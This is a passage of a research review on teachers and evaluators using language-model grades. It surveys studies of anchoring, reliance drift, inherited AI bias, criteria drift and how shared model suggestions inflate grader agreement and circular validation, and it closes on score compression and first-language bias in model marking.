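Two registered trials would supply the comparison missing from the Greek experiment. The first, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), was designed to recruit 1,500 teachers to grade several short pieces of work. Some would see no AI grade, some a suggested grade, and some the same grade with context from the rubric and a one-sentence reason. For some pieces of work, the researchers would also vary whether the suggestion was accurate.

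Comparing the teachers who saw a suggested grade with those who did not would show how much the suggestion shifts teachers' grades on average. Varying the suggestion's accuracy would show whether teachers follow good suggestions more than bad ones, as justified reliance requires. But every suggestion comes from an AI, so the design can't separate anchoring from automation bias. To separate them, some teachers would have to see the same number from a colleague, and others would have to know that it was random.

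The other trial is closer to ordinary marking. For *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali planned to have 3,000 teachers each mark one authentic handwritten script:

- 1,000 would work without AI
- 1,000 would have an ordinary chatbot
- 500 would have an assistant designed to give fair guidance
- 500 would have one designed to be harsh.

The researchers would also vary the student's name at random, to see whether AI increases or reduces any bias linked to the name. If teachers with the harsh assistant gave lower marks than those without AI, that would be direct evidence that a model can change the grade a teacher would otherwise have given.

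Both trials should have finished collecting data by July 2026, but neither appears to have published results by early December. In August, Monash Business School still described the work on whether AI reduces or amplifies teachers' grading biases as a future project. For now, the best evidence on how strongly a visible mark influences an experienced marker comes from studies by Murphy (1979) and Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in which the earlier marks came from other people.

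## Whether teachers' reliance and standards change with repeated use

The Greek teachers who reviewed a mark of 5 did so once, and the exam-board studies compared single re-markings. A teacher who works with a model all year sees thousands of its grades, sometimes several for the same script. With practice, the teacher may get better at judging when to follow the model, but can also mistake a repeated opinion for new information.

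### Counting one opinion twice

Suppose a teacher gives an essay 8, sees the model's 5 and settles on 7. That move is justified if the model's errors have twice the variance of the teacher's. A week later the teacher reopens the essay, sees the same 5 and again moves a third of the way towards it, and later does so once more. The table sets the teacher's error variance at 1.

| Moves towards the 5 | Teacher's grade | Total weight on the model's grade | Error variance |
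|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 0.70 | 1.08 |

The grade of 7 already takes full account of the model's 5. Each later move toward 5 counts the model's grade again, and after the third the teacher would have done better on average to ignore the model. Two graders who keep closing a fixed share of the gap between their grades on a single script, as in the two-share model, make this mistake from the second round on.

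The argument fails if the model gives a new reason. If a teacher learns from the model's second comment that the essay misquotes a source, and confirms this by checking, the misquotation is new evidence and the teacher should lower the grade for it. Repeating the same complaint in different words adds no evidence. Running the model again adds a little, because its grades vary from run to run. If a tenth of its error variance comes from differences between runs, averaging two runs lowers the variance from 2 to 1.9 and raises the justified weight from 0.33 to 0.34, which hardly affects the grade.

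It also fails if each round uses new essays. The model's grade for a new essay is new evidence about that essay, so the teacher can move the justified share of the way toward it each time. But the teacher would be double counting again if they treated the model's grades as evidence about how strict to be. Suppose the model marks 30 essays an average of two points lower than the teacher does. The teacher may see this as 30 separate judgments against their standard, but one harsh standard applied to all 30 essays would produce the same pattern. More essays make it more certain that the model is harsher than the teacher, but no more likely that the model is right.

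### Evaluators in Ghana who followed the model less over time

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports on people grading many pieces of work alongside a language model, though in hiring rather than in schools. The study took place at a non-profit in Ghana that places recent graduates as teachers in deprived rural schools. In 2023, 697 eligible applicants each answered six essay questions. Evaluators, who were employees or alumni of the programme, graded every answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric. A 2023 version of GPT-4 graded the same 4,182 answers using the rubric and the organisation's instructions, with no graded examples.

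For 328 of the applications, evaluators recorded their own grade, then saw GPT-4's grade and entered a final grade. GPT-4 did not learn from their grades, so only the evaluators could change how they graded. The table shows how often pairs of grades matched exactly.

| Pair of grades | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| Evaluator's first grade and GPT-4's | 36% |
| Evaluator's final grade and GPT-4's | 47.7% |
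| Two evaluators working separately | 44% |
| GPT-4 and a second run of GPT-4 | 78.5% |

After seeing GPT-4's grades, evaluators agreed with it slightly more than two evaluators agreed with each other, but most of the disagreement remained. Evaluators revised their grade in only 28.5% of the cases where it differed from GPT-4's, usually by about one point. Across all disagreements, they moved an average of about 0.3 points toward GPT-4's grade. The typical gap was 1.4 points, so their weight on advice was roughly 0.2.

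The teachers' first grades may have limited how much they adjusted. In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues had people rate companies' credit in repeated sessions. People were more likely to adjust their first estimate when an AI's advice was further from it, but that estimate remained a strong anchor.

The evaluators in Ghana were also much more likely to revise a grade when GPT-4's was lower (62% of grades) than when it was higher (23%). They may have preferred severity, or they may have sensibly allowed for GPT-4's generosity, since its grades averaged 3.7 and theirs averaged 3.0. An evaluator who knew about this gap would subtract 0.7 from each of GPT-4's grades. If the evaluator gave an answer a 3, a 4 from GPT-4 would then count as 3.3, which is little reason to revise, while a 2 would count as 1.3. The revision rates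 alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

#### What changed with experience

Awuah and colleagues divided each evaluator's applications into a first, middle and last third. On answers that applicants seemed to have written themselves, evaluators overrode GPT-4 in 71% of disagreements in the first third, and this share rose by about 12 percentage points by the last third. The share of disagreements in which they revised their first grades started at 37% and fell by about 13 points over the same period. Adjusting for features of the applications shrinks the fall in revisions to 9 points, which is no longer statistically significant, but the rise in overrides remains.

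The paper's explanation involves the applicants' own use of AI. Detection software classed 45% of the answers as AI-written. GPT-4 graded those answers about 0.45 points higher than the others, while the evaluators' first grades were about 0.28 points higher. Evaluators initially rewarded AI-written answers about as much as GPT-4 did but gradually stopped, so their independent grades on these answers moved away from the model's. Awuah and colleagues think evaluators lost trust in GPT-4 after seeing that it did not mark such answers down.

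Fatigue could have contributed, since entering the same grade again is the quickest way to finish. The researchers randomised which applications came with assistance, but not how experienced the evaluators were when they graded each one.

For half of the assisted applications, the evaluators in Ghana also saw GPT-4's rationale for each grade. With the rationale, they followed GPT-4 more often on answers that applicants had written themselves, but not on AI-written ones. The tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment followed an AI more when it gave reasons, whether it was right or wrong. The evaluators in Ghana, however, had an objection that GPT-4's reasons did not address.

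Evaluators knew from the start whether they would see GPT-4's grade, and they spent at least 10% less time on their own first grade when they expected to see it. The whole process still took 13 to 17% longer than grading alone, because they then had to consider any disagreement with GPT-4. A first grade can therefore be independent but less careful than it would have been without a model.

#### Whose grades chose better applicants

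Random assignment determined whether the evaluators' unassisted grades, their assisted grades or GPT-4's grades decided who went on to a day of in-person assessment. The assessors did not know which grades had been used to select each applicant.

| | Evaluators alone | Evaluators with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 194 | 328 | 175 |
| Passed to in-person stage | 59.3% | 66.2% | 92.6% |
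| Received an offer | 20.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% |
| Hired | 14.9% | 16.5% | 26.3% |
| Offers as a share of those passed | 34.7% | 38.2% | 42.0% |

GPT-4 alone produced significantly more offers and hires than evaluators did, with or without assistance, and assistance gave the evaluators no significant gain. Much of GPT-4's advantage came from passing almost everyone. If the evaluators working alone had also passed 92.6% of applicants, and the share of passed applicants who received offers had stayed the same, their offer rate would have been 32%. The higher pass rate therefore accounts for about three fifths of the difference. One would expect the extra applicants to be weaker, but the success rate among those passed did not fall.

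Awuah and colleagues also compared the applicants each method ranked highest. Applicants in roughly the top 50 of GPT-4's ranking were 17 percentage points more likely to receive an offer than those in roughly the top 50 of the unaided evaluators' ranking. The difference between GPT-4 and assisted evaluators was not statistically significant. This is reasonably good evidence that GPT-4 ranked applicants better than unaided people did, but weak evidence that it outperformed assisted people.

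The evaluation method mattered most for applicants whose whole application was AI-written. About 43% of them received offers when GPT-4 decided, compared with 16% when assisted evaluators did. Evaluators had grown most suspicious when judging these applications, so relying less on the model over time probably made their decisions worse. A teacher who overrides a model more each term may be learning its weaknesses or just growing tired of it.

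### When people's own answers drift towards the system's

Laboratory experiments have found movement in the opposite direction. In the first experiment in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers classified 65% of new arrays as more sad.

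The network exaggerated the lean because the human answers were inconsistent, so it could learn little from them except which answer was more common. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad", its own lean stayed at 3 points, but when they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it classified every array as sad. A grading model trained on an inconsistent teacher's marks might exaggerate that teacher's habits in the same way, although the experiment did not involve grading.

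New participants first judged 150 arrays alone. They then judged 300 more in six blocks, this time answering, seeing another answer and having the chance to change their own. Four groups of 50 saw answers from either the network or other people, with the source labelled correctly or incorrectly. The table shows how often participants' first answers were "more sad", and how often they switched when the other answer differed.

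| Source of the other answer | Label | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block | Switched after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| Network | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | Person | 51.5% on average, no significant change | | 11.3% |

Participants gave their first answers before they saw the network's answer to the same array, so they could not have been copying it. Among those who knew they were working with an AI, these first answers moved most of the way towards the network's rate of 65%. The label alone largely determined how readily people switched, but their first answers moved most when the network's answers were both labelled as an AI's and produced by one.

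A second experiment suggests that people learn good judgement from a system as well as bad. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. In follow-up studies of 50 people each, five blocks with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points made people's own estimates about 5 points too high. Five blocks with a perfectly accurate algorithm reduced their average error by 3.6 points. Both effects grew with practice. In the main experiment, participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equal.

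This means that regularly using a more accurate model could improve a teacher's unaided grading, while using a biased one could make it worse without the teacher noticing. However, the experiments differ from classroom grading, since participants only glimpsed faces or dots, while a teacher can reread an essay and consult a rubric. Glickman and Sharot also note that it can be rational to learn from a system one believes to be superior, and they leave open how long the effect lasts.

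### Errors that remain when the AI is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens after AI help ends, using a task with a clear rule. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples and diagnosed a fictitious disease by deciding whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave the right advice for 50 of 60 samples. It was always wrong about the other ten, which had 40% dark cells and which people working alone rarely misjudged.

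In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the AI's advice misclassified 2.2 of these ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. The next two experiments, with about 200 people each, added a second phase in which some participants lost or gained the advice. The table gives error rates on the samples that the AI got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
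|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, the AI raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while it was on, and the rate was still 13 points higher after it was turned off. In the third, the error rate barely fell when the AI was turned off. People who had worked with the AI also tended to extend its mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which no answer was correct. Reliance also grew during the assisted phase, with errors more frequent in the second half than in the first.

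In the third experiment, the group that worked alone first had shown that it could do the task, but it made as many errors as the other group once the AI's advice appeared. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this, since 81% of participants in that experiment reported that the AI had made errors. Error rates varied so widely between individuals that some people must have copied most of the mistakes while others copied almost none. A school that looked only at the average could miss a few teachers who had started to make the same errors as the model.

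Vicente and Matute describe the effect as long-term, but the unassisted phase directly followed the assisted one. They suggest that participants may have learned a new criterion from the AI, or may simply have needed time to start looking carefully again. Only the first explanation would be a lasting change in a teacher's standard.

Their follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), suggests that the effect is partial and that a warning can reduce it. In it, 175 students did the same task. Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy made errors on 29% of the critical samples with the AI and 19% after it was gone. Those who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% and then 7%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the second half of the assisted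 phase, so the experiment does not establish that the warning prevented lasting effects. In a later experiment in the same series, people who received a warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

Professionals may change in a similar way. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out and adopted the model's criteria.

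### Why people drifted in opposite directions

The evaluators in Ghana moved away from the model, while the laboratory participants moved towards theirs. One possible explanation is that disagreement was easier to notice in Ghana. GPT-4's judgements differed from the evaluators' on almost two thirds of the answers, mostly in the same direction, and the evaluators could give a reason for rejecting them. The tissue-sample AI was right five times out of six, so people had good reason to follow it and little practice in resisting it. The network's bias towards sadness was noticeable only over many arrays, and each of its answers was plausible.

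If this explanation is right, better models will make deference more likely. The best current models match human examiners on some tasks, so a teacher will see long runs of reasonable grades with occasional faults of a particular kind. This pattern resembles the tissue-sample experiment more than the Ghanaian one. But no experiment has tested the explanation directly, and the studies also differed in the participants' training and the time they spent on each judgement.

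### When the teacher's criteria change

A teacher's grades can also change because the teacher's criteria have changed. Criteria drift is a change in a grader's criteria caused by the outputs being graded. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) after watching nine industry practitioners judge a language model's work. The model had to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The practitioners gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down while software turned their criteria into automatic checks.

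Participants needed criteria to grade, but they discovered some of them only by grading. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing ones to suit what the model produced. Two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. But one of the two also kept to a rule they no longer believed in, giving some answers a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

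The participants were software developers and other specialists, not teachers, and had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar and colleagues argue that more time would not necessarily settle the participants' criteria, because the criteria depended on the particular outputs. They note that teachers also often revise rubrics as they find common errors in students' work.

Criteria drift can make it look as if the model has learned the teacher's standard. Suppose a mathematics teacher gives full marks only to proofs that justify every step, while the model gives full marks to proofs that justify most of them. After correcting the model 20 times, the teacher changes the rubric to "most steps", and they agree on the next batch. The school's records show a new rubric followed by better agreement, as they would if the model had learned the teacher's standard, but here the teacher adopted the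 model's. The teacher would now apply the looser rule even without seeing the model's grade, so the change isn't just deference on individual scripts.

#### Improvement or accommodation

A changed criterion is an improvement if it brings grades closer to the quality the assessment is meant to measure. If it only makes the teacher and the model disagree less, it is accommodation. If the mathematics teacher realised that the old rule penalised students for leaving out steps any reader could supply, the new rule is better, even though the model's grades prompted the change. But if the course is meant to teach students to justify every step, the new rule is worse, even if it means fewer corrections.

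A teacher can test the new rule by trying to defend it using only the students' work and the aims of the course. A colleague who has not seen the model's grades could read the same proofs and choose between the two rules. The teacher can also consider whether a different model would have led to the same change. If the school changes provider and the rule no longer seems necessary, it was probably an adjustment to the old model. For the extracted names, whether "most" is a better rule than "all" depends on what the list is for, not on how often the model broke the stricter rule.

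Evaluators who drift away from a model don't necessarily grade better either. When the evaluators in Ghana reduced the extra credit they gave AI-written answers, they were in effect adding a criterion that wasn't in their rubric. There was little support for this criterion in the later assessments. When evaluators worked alone, applicants with wholly AI-written applications received offers at almost the same rate as the others, 20% against 21%.

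Criteria can also converge without either side adopting the other's. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared criteria from experts, ordinary users and five language models for judging AI-written answers in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Each wrote criteria after reading only the task and again after reading the answers. The second sets were more alike because they all drew on features found in the answers. The experts and users also responded to errors and omissions, but the models did not. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone could therefore build an answer's faults into the criteria for judging it. A teacher and a model that both refine a rubric using the same batch of scripts could similarly agree on criteria based on what those scripts contain and overlook what is missing from them.

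### What the longer records leave out

To track whether a person and a model each move toward the other, a study would need the person's unaided judgements and a model that learns from that person's corrections, over at least three rounds. The table shows what the studies closest to this design recorded.

| Study | Period covered | Unaided judgements over time | System learned from users |
|---|---|---|---|
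| Awuah and colleagues | First, middle and last third of each evaluator's applications | Yes | No |
| Glickman and Sharot | Six blocks of 50 judgements | Yes | No, trained once on other people's answers |
| Vicente and Matute | One session in two phases | Yes | No |
| Woodrow and colleagues | Four rounds of course assignments | No | Yes, after each assignment |

None of these studies recorded changes in both the people and the model. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, a network trained on one group's answers influenced later groups of different people. The researchers did not retrain the network on those later groups' answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the bias would have kept growing, levelled off or faded. Woodrow and colleagues did retrain their model between rounds, but only on comments, and they did not test whether the teaching assistants' own standards had changed. Any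 account of how a teacher and a model adapt to each other is therefore an inference from studies that did not measure it directly.

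## What convergence does to the reliability and validity of grades

Agreement between two graders is evidence of reliability only if they work independently, because most of their errors then come from something that affects only one of them, such as a lapse of attention or a dislike of long introductions. If both have seen a model's grade first, they can also share the model's errors.

### Two teachers and one suggestion

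Suppose the true quality of students' work has a variance of 4. Each teacher's grade is that quality plus an error with a variance of 1, and the two teachers' errors are unrelated. The correlation between the teachers is the variance their grades share divided by the total variance:

4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80

If two teachers' errors are unrelated, the correlation between their grades equals the squared correlation between either teacher's grades and true quality. A correlation of 0.8 between the teachers then means that 80% of the variation in their grades reflects quality. So although a school can't observe how accurate its grades are, it can learn this from how well its teachers agree.

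Now both teachers see grades from a model whose errors also have a variance of 1, and both move halfway towards them. Each final grade contains half of the teacher's own error and half of the model's, so its error variance is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 and its total variance is 4.5. The model's half-error is the same in both teachers' grades, so it adds ¼ to the variance they share:

correlation between teachers = 4.25 / 4.5 = 0.94

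squared correlation with true quality = 4 / 4.5 = 0.89

The grades have improved, because each teacher has averaged their grade with that of an equally accurate grader. But a school that interprets 0.94 as the reliability of its grades will think 6% of the variation in them is error, when 11% is.

The two figures move further apart if the model is less accurate and the teachers still move halfway.

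| Model's error variance | Correlation between teachers | Squared correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.955 | 0.727 |

A worse model makes the teachers agree slightly more, because it gives them a larger shared error. In the last row, agreement is highest even though the grades are less accurate than they were without the model.

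Comparing the two teachers' grades can't reveal that the model is too harsh. If the model marks everyone one point too low, every final grade falls by half a point. Both teachers' grades fall equally, so the correlation, the kappa and the mean difference between them stay the same. But if grades follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and the pass mark is 5, the share of students who fail rises from 32% to 41%.

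### The Brussels mathematics trial

In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) report that help from GPT-5.1 reduced grading time by about 23% on short handwritten tests from two undergraduate courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. They found agreement comparable to manual grading, and in several cases tighter. The meaning of the agreement figures depends on what the graders saw before they marked.

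In the assisted condition, GPT-5.1 had already graded each answer five times. The human grader saw the student's answer, all five scores, a flag if the scores were inconsistent, the model's reasons, and a provisional score to accept or overrule. In the manual condition, graders saw none of the model's output. Six experienced graders took part, with two assigned to each of six questions. Each grader used both methods on sets of 30 answers, and the two graders assigned to a question used the methods in opposite orders.

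The 23% time saving is plausible but imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 40.5%. (The paper's introduction gives 16%, but the raw times support 23%.) Graders saved about 6% on average on three of the questions and about 37% on the other three. Every grader worked on one question from each group, so differences between graders don't explain the gap. It might be due to practice with the system, but also to easier questions or lighter checking. The timings don't include writing the grading keys, which needed more revision than any other part of the system.

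The table gives the agreement figures as quadratic weighted kappa, using the median of the model's five scores.

| Question | Two graders, manual | First grader and model, assisted | Second grader and model, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 3, question 2A | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Test 3, question 2B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Test 4, question 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Test 4, question 2A | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
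| Test 5, question 1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Test 5, question 2A | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Seven of the 12 assisted figures are higher than the manual figure for the same question. But the manual figures compare people who worked independently, while the assisted figures compare people with a score they had just read. In the variance example, the correlation between a teacher's grades and the model's rises from 0.80 to 0.95 when the teacher moves halfway toward the model's scores, although the model's accuracy hasn't changed. The assisted figures would therefore probably have been high even if the model's scores had made the grading worse.

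The manual condition provides better evidence because its graders had not seen the model's scores, so the grades were independent. These graders differed from GPT-5.1 by a median of one point out of ten, about as much as they differed from each other.

In the assisted condition, the typical difference between a grader and the model shrank, but the mean difference hardly changed because about 3% of the comparisons had very large gaps. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues say this fits an anchoring effect and regard the model's grade as a "stabilising reference". The stability helped students only if the grades moved towards better ones. Vidal Rodeiro could check this in the study of GCSE re-marking because a third group of examiners had marked the same English scripts independently. The Brussels trial reports no such check on its assisted grades.

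The graders did not simply copy the model. On question 2A of the third test, both graders applied a grading step that was missing from the model's key, and agreement with the model fell to 0.50 for one of them.

The provisional score was also the highest of the five, chosen to protect students from marks that were too low. The highest of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the model's scores for one answer have a standard deviation of half a point, the provisional score will average about 0.6 points above the model's mean score. Graders who moved halfway towards it would raise everyone's marks by about 0.3 points. As with the harsh model, this increase could not be detected from how closely the graders agreed with each other.

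#### Agreement after comparing notes

Grades can also lose their independence after the teacher and the model have both finished marking. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 as a grader of a handwritten computer graphics exam at a Saudi university. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, first marked 35 papers without seeing the model's grades, then reread the answers on which the two differed by at least half a mark and corrected whichever grade seemed wrong. Across 20 of the papers, AlGhamdi raised eight human grades to match the model's and overrode seven of the model's. The published correlation of 0.97 was calculated from the corrected grades.

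AlGhamdi changed no grades on the other 15 papers, so they give a cleaner estimate of agreement. On those papers the correlation was 0.95, the average difference was 1.45 marks out of 20 instead of 0.85, and the model's grades were higher than the human grades by an average of 1.18 marks instead of 0.68. Differences between the papers explain some of this contrast, but not all of it, because each of the eight raised grades closed a gap of at least half a mark. Together, those changes reduced the model's average excess by at least 0.2 marks.

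Some of these corrections were surely right, since AlGhamdi had gone back to the marking scheme. But only disagreements prompted a second look, so if the teacher and the model had both given credit for the same wrong answer, the error would have gone unnoticed. This kind of checking can remove errors, but it raises agreement faster than accuracy.

### Circular validation

Teachers' final grades are often also used to test or train a school's model. If the teachers saw the model's suggestions first, the test is circular, because those suggestions helped shape the grades used to judge the model.

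The clearest measurement comes from annotation, which means labelling texts for research. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main dataset, New Yorkers discussed vaccines and the Covid-19 pandemic, and the 20 labels included "mistrust or skepticism" and "family and friends". Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

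| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five people had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 produced its labels once, before anyone saw them. The same labels scored 0.47 against an answer key written by people who had not seen them and 0.79 against a key written by people who had. The score for Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

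The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded about the conversations. Without them, the majority found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, the majority found 19, which moved this from the rarest personal motive to joint second. Annotators who saw suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident. Schroeder and colleagues point out that agreement between annotators also rises when they all see the same suggestions.

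Part of the higher F1 score may be deserved. People miss things, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels for speakers' characteristics, provides some support for this. Its annotators' labels were nearly always right, but on a set of texts chosen for disagreements, they often found only about half of the labels that an expert later settled on. Some of the 15 extra excerpts about data may have been genuine omissions, but Schroeder and colleagues had no independent expert labels to show how many.

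Teachers may also resist suggestions more than online workers labelling an unfamiliar topic. The evaluators in Ghana, who recorded their own grade first, moved it only about a fifth of the way toward GPT-4's. If teachers do resist more, the inflation would be smaller, but it would still make the model look better than it is.

#### A real gain that the test exaggerates

Circular testing can mislead even when the model has improved something. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) show this in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* with search engines, whose developers traditionally pay people to judge whether search results are relevant. They took 60 systems from a 2024 competition and reordered each one's results using judgements from Umbrela, a language model tool for rating relevance. According to human judges, the reordering improved the results.

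They then used Umbrela's judgements to score the reordered results as well. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, which suggests almost perfect rankings, but the human judges' scores for the same systems were only 0.68 to 0.72. Human and Umbrela scores differed on which of two systems was better for 8% of pairs before the reordering and 18% afterwards. As in the variance example, the gain was real but the measure overstated it.

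*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that errors compound when people rubber-stamp a model's judgements and developers then use those judgements to train or calibrate it. The same could happen when a school trains a model on grades that teachers gave with its help, depending on how the teachers respond to it. Suppose the model is one point too harsh, the teachers' own standard is right, and they move halfway towards the model's grades, so that their final grades are half a point too low. If the school then adjusts the model to match these final grades, a test on the same grades will show no average difference, although the model is still half a point too harsh.

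If the teachers' own standard does not change, the next round of assisted grades will be a quarter of a point too low, and the error will keep halving. If working with the model has also lowered the teachers' own standard by half a point, the error will remain, and the teachers and the model will agree perfectly. Errors grow only if something adds to them in each round, as when a model exaggerates a bias in the grades it learns from. The network in Glickman and Sharot's experiment exaggerated a bias in the inconsistent human answers it learned from.

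#### A second model is a weak check

Another company's model may not be an independent check on the first model's grades, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, the errors of three models correlated at an average of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical for human forecasters. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, Llama's labels also matched GPT-4's (an F1 score of 0.62) better than either model's labels matched those of unaided people.

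Choosing the model that best matches human labels may not reduce bias. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found no significant overall relationship between a model's F1 score and its bias, though within individual concepts bias seemed to increase with the score.

Independent human grades are a better standard, but comparing a model with them can't reveal faults that people and models share. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, shows this with simulated data. A better model passed every time when it had the same bias as the people, but about 90% of the time when only the people had the bias, because avoiding their mistakes made it agree with them less. In grading, people and models may share a bias related to essay length.

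### What a model that marks towards the middle does to students

In the largest recent British test of essay marking, language models marked in a way that would be unfair to the best students if teachers deferred to them. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, comes from a project at several UK universities. It compares the marks of three models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) with the official marks of 761 psychology essays, which 125 students volunteered. The figures below are for a weighted average of the three models' marks.

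| University | Same degree class as the human mark | Average difference, out of 100 | QWK with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The researchers chose the prompts using 153 of these essays, so the results may slightly overstate how well the models mark. Every pair of models had a QWK above 0.74, and when the models re-marked 100 essays over five days, Gemini repeated its mark 99% of the time. But the models put almost two thirds of the Manchester Metropolitan essays in a different degree class from the official one.

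All the models marked towards the middle. On average, they marked essays several points lower than people did when the human mark was 75, and several points higher when it was 50. The spread of their marks ranged from 0.47 times the human spread (Gemini at Cambridge) to 0.82 times (Claude at Nottingham).

Some of this compression is regression to the mean, not a fault of the models. An essay marked at 75 is more likely to have had a generous marker than a harsh one. Suppose human marks average 60 and have a reliability of 0.7. A marker who made no errors would then give the essays marked at 75 an average of 70.5 and those marked at 50 an average of 53, and their marks would have √0.7, or 0.84, of the human spread. Claude's 0.82 is close to that, but human marks would need a reliability of only 0.22 to produce Gemini's 0.47. Most of Gemini's compression must therefore come from the model.

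OpRaise also found that the models gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences. These features were almost unrelated to the human marks.

#### The strongest and weakest students

Suppose a model gives each essay a mark half as far from 60 as the fair mark, and a teacher who would otherwise have given the fair mark moves halfway towards the model's. British universities usually award a first-class mark at 70 and a pass at 40.

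| Fair mark | Model's mark | Final mark | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 67.5 | 71.25 | Still a first, by a narrow margin |
| 72 | 66 | 69 | Loses a first |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | No change |
| 50 | 55 | 52.5 | Gains 2.5 marks |
| 38 | 49 | 43.5 | Passes instead of failing |

Moving every mark closer to the class average by the same proportion changes neither the average nor the order of the students. A second teacher who adjusts in the same way will still agree with the first on every mark. The harm occurs at fixed grade boundaries, where one student can lose a first and another can pass without having learned enough, perhaps missing out on help that a fail would have triggered. A school that awards grades by rank would avoid most of this harm.

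Individual errors can be much larger than these averages. Cardiff University reports that in the bioscience study by Kay and colleagues, a model's mark for one essay differed from the human mark by 40 marks. A teacher would probably notice a gap that large, but a consistent pull of three marks is easier to miss because each suggestion looks reasonable on its own.

In other kinds of work, different students are most at risk. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) examined about 800 high school students' explanations of cellular respiration. Models agreed well with a human expert on the best and worst answers and disagreed mostly about those in between, while a second human expert did not have this difficulty. With a detailed rubric, complete and empty answers are easy to recognise, and graders need judgement mainly to award partial credit. A long essay on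 a 100-point scale has no such clear extremes. The models' disagreement with the expert on the biology answers shrank when they received more data from the task.

### Fairness between groups

A model can also score some groups of students more generously than others. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a fine-tuned open-weight model, Gemma 3 27B, to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The essays came in equal numbers from speakers of 11 languages. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band, and the model chose the same band 78% of the time. But within every band, it gave higher scores to writers with European first languages than to those with East Asian first languages.

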